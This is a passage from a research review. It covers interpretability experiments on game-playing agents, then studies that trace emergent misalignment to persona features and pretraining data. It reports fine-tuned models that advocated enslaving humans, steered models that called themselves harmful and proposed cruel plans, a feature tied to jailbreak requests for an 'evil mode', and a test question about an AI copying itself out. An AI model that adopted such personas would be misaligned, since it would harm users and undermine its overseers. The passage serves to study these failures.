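Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This is strong causal evidence that the agent uses the direction to avoid buzzsaws. The agent also has other ways of detecting them, because the edited agent still failed less often than the original agent did when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible (32.20% of levels). Repeating the edit removed at most about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws before it damaged other skills.

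The coin scores predict behaviour less well. When Langosco and colleagues tested the published network on levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin and ran right, as their own agents did. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have affected the result. Either way, the positive scores were not evidence that the agent would follow a moved coin, because they described the critic's estimate on levels where the coin was always near the end, and the critic doesn't choose the actions.

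### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

Researchers could use Langosco and colleagues' maze agents to look for the intended goal inside a network that often pursued a different one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, such as that from the choice point to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the choice was not random.

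Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network were active at the position of the cheese. They identified these channels by eye, then tested them with activation patching in 200 mazes. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's preferred action at the choice point in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's position. They also seem to carry other information that affects its choice, since the second figure would otherwise have been close to zero.

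Changing a single activation could also redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, a value tuned by hand on one maze, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They then removed the cheese and computed the average probability of each step along the direct path to a target square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The edits don't account for all of that probability, because some target squares lie on the agent's usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

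Their steering experiments show why it matters to test both adding and subtracting a vector. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had no effect. They also computed a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it had no effect. The corner vector can therefore produce the unwanted behaviour, but there is no evidence that the agent depends on it when ignoring the cheese without intervention.

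### One attention output at a time in Minecraft

In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Sonia Joseph and co-workers tried ablation on the much larger Minecraft agent VPT. VPT has 64 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier frames. According to Jucys and colleagues, Joseph and co-workers replaced the output of each head in turn with its average. Ablating head 0.9, in the first layer, considerably changed how strongly the agent favoured attacking over other actions but did not affect whether it completed its tasks.

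Jucys and colleagues repeated the test in finer detail on a recording of VPT punching the villager under the tree. They set each of the 8,192 head outputs (128 per head) to zero separately, for every frame of a 15-second episode, and measured the change in the probability of attacking. Head 0.9 again had the largest effects in its layer. But no single output had much effect on any frame where the attack probability was close to 0% or 100%.

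Log-probabilities showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the small effect isn't only due to a probability near 100% having little room to change. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because if many outputs favour attacking, removing one changes little, as with the interchangeable documents. Larger ablations had more effect. When Jucys and colleagues wiped VPT's memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and couldn't craft anything.

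Ablating whole groups of parts doesn't always solve the problem, because other parts may compensate. In a project included in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied "backup heads", transformer heads that take over a function when researchers ablate all the heads that normally perform it. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

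The Minecraft recording also limits what the ablations can show. Replaying the same frames made the experiment exactly repeatable, but the game could not respond to a changed action. A small change in an action's probability might matter a great deal over a full episode, or the agent might correct it a moment later.

### Plans in Sokoban

More recent studies look for something more complicated than an object detector. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC, a network that plays the game well although its designers gave it no planning procedure or model of the game. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid that matches the board.

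Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read a plan from the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes were much more accurate than probes trained on the board itself. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

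To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which it normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. They also compared the probe vectors with random vectors of similar size.

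| Layer changed | Agent took the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box took the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases. For the agent's own route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked much of the time. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

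*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a network of this kind contains a plan that affects its behaviour and predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were unnecessary. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them "path channels". A typical path channel stands for one direction, and high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there.

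Researchers tested the labels by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps, while still letting it respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. In another test, they edited activations to make the agent choose a different move across a set of 10,000 moves.

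| What the researchers edited | Successful changes of move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Direction found by a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Direction found by an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The first row is weak evidence about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move. The comparison with probes is more useful. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, because they improve its predictions, so editing along the probe's direction is less effective. The figure for agent-movement channels is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

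Once the channels were labelled, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning method from the weights. Some weights start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others extend the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This was only one level, but a wrong account of the weights would have been unlikely to predict the result.

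Other recent studies of game-playing agents rely more on association. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probing method of Bush and colleagues to new Sokoban networks. The decoded plans are consistent with a shallower network making up for planning less at each move by continuing to plan over later moves. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a small agent that must work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. Individual autoencoder features matched particular actions under particular rules. Steering the agent with those features could test whether it uses them.

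Language-model agents are harder to study with these techniques. Jucys and colleagues point out that researchers can test a language model's ability to tell which year comes later with many short, nearly identical prompts, but reproducing an agent's behaviour means recreating its environment and the actions that preceded it. If a patch makes a tool-using model issue a different command, all later tool outputs may change too, and the patched and unpatched runs soon have no matching steps to compare. Developers could instead stop the transcript just before a harmful action and measure how a patch changes that action's probability. This has the same weakness as using recorded Minecraft frames, since the agent might still do the same harm in another way a few steps later.

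### Effects through an unused pathway

Patching along a direction, instead of replacing a whole activation, can produce a real effect for a misleading reason. Aleksandar Makelov and co-workers described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). For example, a network might have three activations and output the sum of the second and third. The first and third are both 1 when an obstacle is ahead and −1 when the path is clear, and the second is always 0.

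| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear path | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Clear path, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The network detects obstacles through the third activation. But suppose researchers patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two. The obstacle and clear runs differ along this direction because their first activations differ, so the patch adds 1 to both the first and the second. The output then moves halfway to its value in the obstacle run. Since the output ignores the first activation, it moves only because the patch activates a dormant pathway through the second, which never normally changes. The result makes the direction look as if it carries the obstacle signal.

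Makelov and co-workers found cases like this in language models. Methods that search for the direction with the largest patching effect seem especially prone to this problem, because a dormant pathway can increase the effect. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second activation, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

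Zhengxuan Wu and co-workers replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and co-workers trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every direction that fails the check. But it doesn't refute the toy example, so a patching effect alone still doesn't establish that a network normally uses a direction.

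The concern also applies to steering, because adding a large vector can push activations to values they never normally reach. Setting an activation to 5.5 in the maze agent showed that the network responds to such a signal. The evidence that the agent uses the channels in ordinary mazes comes mainly from the patching experiment, which copied in values from real mazes.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

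Even when every intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may fit the results. A *circuit* is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. Suppose an agent has two identical obstacle detectors and jumps if either is active. If researchers keep one detector and switch off everything else that isn't needed for jumping, the agent still jumps correctly, whichever detector they keep. The two resulting circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly and are equally small, so the tests give no reason to prefer either.

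In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and co-workers (2025) examined how common this is. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When they instead started from a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted and that one algorithm could fit in several places.

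Larger networks might have fewer equally good explanations, because their tasks are more demanding, or more, because they have more parts. Nobody can search them exhaustively to find out. Méloux and co-workers also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. That is reasonable for steering but less reassuring for developers who want to remove a harmful behaviour, because deleting one of two identical detectors leaves the agent jumping as before.

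Separate training runs can also reach different solutions. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and found that they learned very different solutions, even with a tightly restricted architecture. They conclude that inspecting single heads or weight matrices can be misleading. The Sokoban results are more encouraging, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path-extending weights and the same suppression of weaker routes in four more networks trained with other seeds.

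### From mechanism to training

All of these interventions act on the finished network, so they can show that the agent uses a certain signal to avoid buzzsaws or plan a route, but not why training produced that signal.

Some of the same studies did vary the training. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The average share judged interpretable rose from 20% with 100 levels to about 84% with 100,000. The judgements were subjective and the researchers could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, but the comparison is directly relevant to how the data shaped the features. Mini and colleagues compared agents trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes, and found that distance from the cheese predicted behaviour in most of the agents.

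Saved copies of a network from different points in training can show when a mechanism appeared. Bush and colleagues examined a copy from every million training steps, up to 50 million. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well. These two changes are correlated, but a third factor, such as general improvement at the game, could have caused both.

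The mechanism behind the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes is fairly clear, but its origin isn't. Each step in training cost the agent 0.1 points, so one would expect it to value long routes less, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of route length in the strength of the path channels. The agent usually picks the shorter route because path segments grow at a fixed pace, so the shorter route joins up first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe it as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and say that its goal differs harmlessly from its reward.

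The step penalty may have caused the agent's preference for the shorter route, or the preference may follow from any method that builds routes one square at a time. Editing the finished network can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to train new agents without the penalty, using several random seeds, and check whether those agents still prefer the shorter route.

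## Tracing harmful personas to pretraining documents

Researchers have tried hardest to trace an internal feature back to training text in the case of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning examples contained nothing like this, so they can't be the whole explanation.

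### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, proposed that the rest of the explanation lies in pretraining. In learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would give that advice. The character's other bad habits then appear in answers on other subjects.

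Researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with 1,000 of the features that rose. The feature most effective at causing or suppressing misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

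The evidence that the feature came from pretraining is less direct. The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, so it would have missed any feature that fine-tuning created. Two other results make a pretraining origin more likely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found a working "evil" direction in OLMo 3 after only about 0.22% of pretraining. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and conveys far less about how to be malicious than thousands of written examples, so the model presumably drew on something it had already learned. One of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

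### From misaligned answers to web pages

Neither result identifies the text from which a model learned its malicious characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step search for that text. The researchers compared feature activity in misaligned and benign models, steered with the features they found most suspicious, searched web documents for text that activated those features, and fine-tuned on what they found.

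They began by fine-tuning four open chat models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on good answers in the same fields. An LLM judge then scored 240 answers from each model to eight open-ended questions. The harmful data made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, while the good data never made more than 0.42% misaligned. For each autoencoder feature, they computed

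shift = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the benign model

Using the benign fine-tune as the baseline removes changes that come from learning about medicine or law in general. Most of the features with large shifts had no obvious connection to harm and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. The researchers therefore read descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model by hand, favouring those for sarcasm, manipulation and *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules).

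In the second step, they added each chosen feature to the activations of a benign model. They counted only steering strengths at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Highest misalignment after fine-tuning | Highest from steering one feature | Chosen features that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 62% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 35% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 25% | 4 of 33 |
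| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 16% | 5 of 25 |

The feature behind the 62% activates on requests that an assistant switch to an "evil" or uncensored mode. When steered, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

The size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its effect under steering, so developers who looked only at the features that fine-tuning had changed most would often have picked ones that do nothing. A control experiment in three of the models supports this. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same pool of 200 with large shifts. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by hand. Choosing features by their descriptions therefore helped a great deal, even though most of the chosen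 features also failed. The control left out Gemma 3, so the 62% result has no random comparison, although a random feature would be unlikely to come close.

A feature can cause misalignment when added to a model without being the reason a fine-tuned model is misaligned. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak feature lowered misalignment from 35% to 5% in the model trained on harmful medical answers, but only from 25% to 16% in the model trained on harmful legal answers. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for moralising about gender roles made 35% of answers misaligned, but subtracting it from the model trained on harmful legal answers lowered misalignment only slightly, from 17% to 15%.

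In the third step, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data, drawn equally from 24 topics. They ranked the documents by their average activation of each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The top results included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and angry opinion posts. Sarcasm features activated on mockery about many subjects, so filtering by topic would miss much of it.

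As with any similarity search, a high rank doesn't show that a document helped to create the feature. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, which suggests that the search found relevant text. However, training on any web text might account for some of the increase.

### Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents

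Finally, Vetter and colleagues tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000 and had a language model write a user request for each. They made two versions of the training data. In the first, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the web page but kept its content, tone and meaning. In the second, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The results below are for 1,000 examples and the higher of two learning rates tested on both versions.

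| Training data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random documents | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from retrieved documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on the same documents caused misalignment, but much less than the harmful medical, legal and security answers had.

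This breaks the chain between the third and fourth steps. A page about a villain can strongly activate a villain feature without teaching a chat model to behave like a villain. One reason may be that the villain in a story is somebody else, whereas in a harmful question-and-answer pair the assistant itself gives the bad advice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining forms the persona and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. That would explain the result, but the synthetic pairs also differed from the documents in other ways. A language model wrote them and was free to depart from the page, so they may have been more harmful than the original documents.

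The content of the documents still mattered. Across four comparisons, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on pairs based on retrieved documents, and 2.3% after training on pairs based on random ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the retrieved content accounts for most of the effect. The table supports this for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where the rate was 6.3% with retrieved documents and already 3.8% with random ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so these proportions could also change with a different random seed.

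Matching the documents to a model's own feature brought no clear benefit either. At the same learning rate, Gemma 2 became more misaligned with pairs based on the documents for Gemma 3's jailbreak feature (8.3%) than with pairs based on the documents for its own (6.3%). Gemma 3 also became more misaligned with pairs based on its own documents (10.4%) than with pairs based on Gemma 2's (5.8%). Gemma 3's documents seem to have been the better source of pairs for both models.

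The human-written text's failure to cause much misalignment is also less conclusive than it looks. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent, and 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent, so at most 27% could count. Gemma 3 stayed more coherent with a tenfold lower learning rate, but then few of its answers were misaligned after training on either the human-written documents (2.5%) or the synthetic pairs (2.1%). None of the settings shows what happens when a model learns a lot from human-written text and stays coherent.

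Wang and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on human-written text, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model gave misaligned answers almost only when it was also becoming incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Training a chat model on text unlike its own may therefore damage it in general ways, whatever the text is about.

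The eight test questions could also have failed to elicit bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. Similarly, a model trained on villain stories might behave badly only when a prompt resembles such a story.

Even a conclusive failure wouldn't show where the features came from. The makers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the million documents were a stand-in, and outsiders don't know whether any of the models trained on them. Fine-tuning also tests only whether a document can bring out a persona in a finished chat model. A document that fails this test could still have helped form the persona during pretraining.

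### One persona or several

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format more directly by changing it while keeping the content the same. In one dataset of odd tastes, a user asks what music the assistant likes and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same reply. They also converted bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average, so format is plausibly part of the explanation for Vetter and colleagues' result.

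Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. In OLMo 3.1, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction had almost no similarity (−0.04) to the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. They also found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the base model represented similarly to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and how evil the answers were. Models that were simply told to act evil did not show this pattern.

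These results are evidence against a single persona that takes over everywhere. They are compatible with several persona features, each strengthened most on prompts like the training data. Vetter and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest several features, since different ones produced different kinds of misalignment. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. In three of their four datasets, the prompts nearest the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern.

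### Changing the pretraining data

Testing how pretraining text affects a model requires changing the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed most material about AI, including stories about hostile machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

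The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One is about what an AI should do if it finds a way to copy itself to an outside server. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503. The figures are how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions covered by synthetic documents | Other questions |
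|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that human-written text can shape this kind of behaviour when it is in the pretraining data, unlike in Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. But the filter was crude. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and in the later, smaller training stage it flagged documents such as a podcast transcript advertising a networking course. With only one training run per condition, the experiment can't show that stories about hostile AI caused the difference.

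Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question, so a low score on those questions might mostly reflect practice. The 6% score on questions the documents didn't cover makes that explanation less likely. The documents about badly behaved AI made no difference outside the situations they described.

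The benefit of pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen those documents. The model that had seen documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so a document's effect after pretraining can be a poor guide to its effect on the finished model.

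Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as spreading ten times as much synthetic text over the whole of training. The misalignment rates after post-training without the special instruction were 15% and 13% respectively. All of these models only picked answers, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with a real opportunity to copy itself.

All four models became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so none of the changes to pretraining prevented emergent misalignment. If text about hostile AI had supplied the persona that fine-tuning strengthens, removing it should have helped. But the filter targeted AI and other non-human characters, so it would have missed most of the human villains, abuse and sarcasm that Vetter and colleagues retrieved. A better test would remove that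 material too. It might not need a full pretraining run, because an "evil" direction appears early in OLMo 3's pretraining, although the earliest version of that direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one.

Filtering has worked better at keeping knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models the same size as those of Tice and colleagues. On questions that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information if a prompt contained it.

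O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, because only a few documents contain them, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. If malice and sarcasm are spread across the web as widely as Vetter and colleagues' search suggests, the documents that teach them are largely interchangeable, and a filter would have to remove nearly all of them to make a difference. This explanation is tentative, because the filters for biology and for toxic text also differed in how they worked and how much they removed.

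## Filtering out suspect examples and retraining

The effects of filtering are easier to test in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because it is practical to repeat fine-tuning many times. In a *filter-and-retrain test*, researchers remove the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, train again from the same starting point, and compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random. They need this comparison because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing. All the tests described here used chat models, not agents.

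### A planted cause

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) first tested several filtering methods on a behaviour whose cause they knew. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained on the rest.

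| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers after retraining | Share of the risky advice removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% | 0% |
| At random | 13.9% | 50% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 71% |
| Activations | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
| LLM judge | 0% | 97% |
| Known source of each example | 0% | 100% |

The activation method picked out training examples on which fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations in the same direction as it had on prompts that bring out the behaviour. It removed slightly less of the risky advice than EK-FAC did but left half as much misalignment, perhaps because the examples it removed were more harmful.

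EK-FAC may have done no better than random removal. The gap between them was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone, because each figure comes from only 800 answers. But influence functions did better in the filtering tests by Kowal and colleagues and in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which computed the gradient of the behaviour by contrasting aligned and misaligned answers to the same question. The contrast may have helped because it cancels out whatever all answers have in common, such as being in English.

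A filter may also have to remove nearly all the harmful examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that OLMo 3 became at least as misaligned when trained on a random 5% of the bad career advice, about 295 examples, as when trained on the full dataset. Training on 1% was not enough. The training data included no harmless examples to dilute the bad advice, so the threshold would probably be higher in Rosser and Lee's experiment, where the LLM judge left 163 risky examples in place.

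### Ordinary behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to behaviours that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data its developers used for supervised fine-tuning. They picked seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks
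- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest, and in a second round the top 25%. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal. For the other behaviours, the methods generally did no better than removing examples at random. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so that training run had probably failed to produce a working assistant.

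The result for feelings is especially surprising. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet after Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often. Removing those 50 would be a more direct test, because the LLM judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. However, nearly the same instructions had worked on the financial advice, so the wording is unlikely to explain all the failures.

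Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned one copy of the mid-trained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models showed most of the seven behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. When the researchers supplemented the coding problems with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, refusal came back. Removing these examples lowers refusal and adding them raises it, which is good evidence that, as a group, they cause it.

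The coding result also suggests that the filters may have failed because, for these behaviours, there is no small group of responsible examples to find. If almost any set of assistant answers can produce a behaviour, no 10% of the data matters more than any other 10%, and filtering by even a perfect ranking would do no better than removing examples at random. The failures therefore don't show that the methods ranked the examples wrongly.

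### Taught or brought out

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals in very many examples. Or the mid-trained model may already contain assistant-like characters with these behaviours, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data may bring them out.

Several results favour the second explanation. OLMo 3's mid-training data include an earlier instruction dataset that its developers reused for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the gap between the two disappeared. They also took answers from the published OLMo 3, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. Its continuations showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings.

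Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering didn't remove this behaviour. The first explanation fits this case better. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, when the researchers started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through mid-training. This suggests that mid-training accounts for only part of the difficulty.

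The experiment was small. Rosser and Lee trained only a low-rank add-on to the model's weights, and 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, which makes it harder to tell whether filtering had removed the behaviour or training had damaged the model. Rosser and Lee also tested each behaviour with only 100 questions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

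Rosser and Lee's clearest attempt to change the data directly is also disputed. They stripped the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold just as often. In a quick replication done with Claude's help, one commenter found that removing the markers did reduce bold, provided they were removed from more than the coding examples. The commenter thought the original test had altered only those examples, although Rosser and Lee describe stripping the markers from the training data in general. The commenter also couldn't reproduce the starting point, because the model in the replication used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning, whereas in the original experiment bold rose from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after it. The commenter cautioned that the replication could contain subtle errors and may have used different questions. Until someone repeats the test with shared code,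 Rosser and Lee's result for bold is weak evidence against filtering.

Someone also commented that the title was misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the study doesn't bear on pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering biology out of pretraining data is therefore compatible with these failures.

### Sycophancy from the choice of teachers

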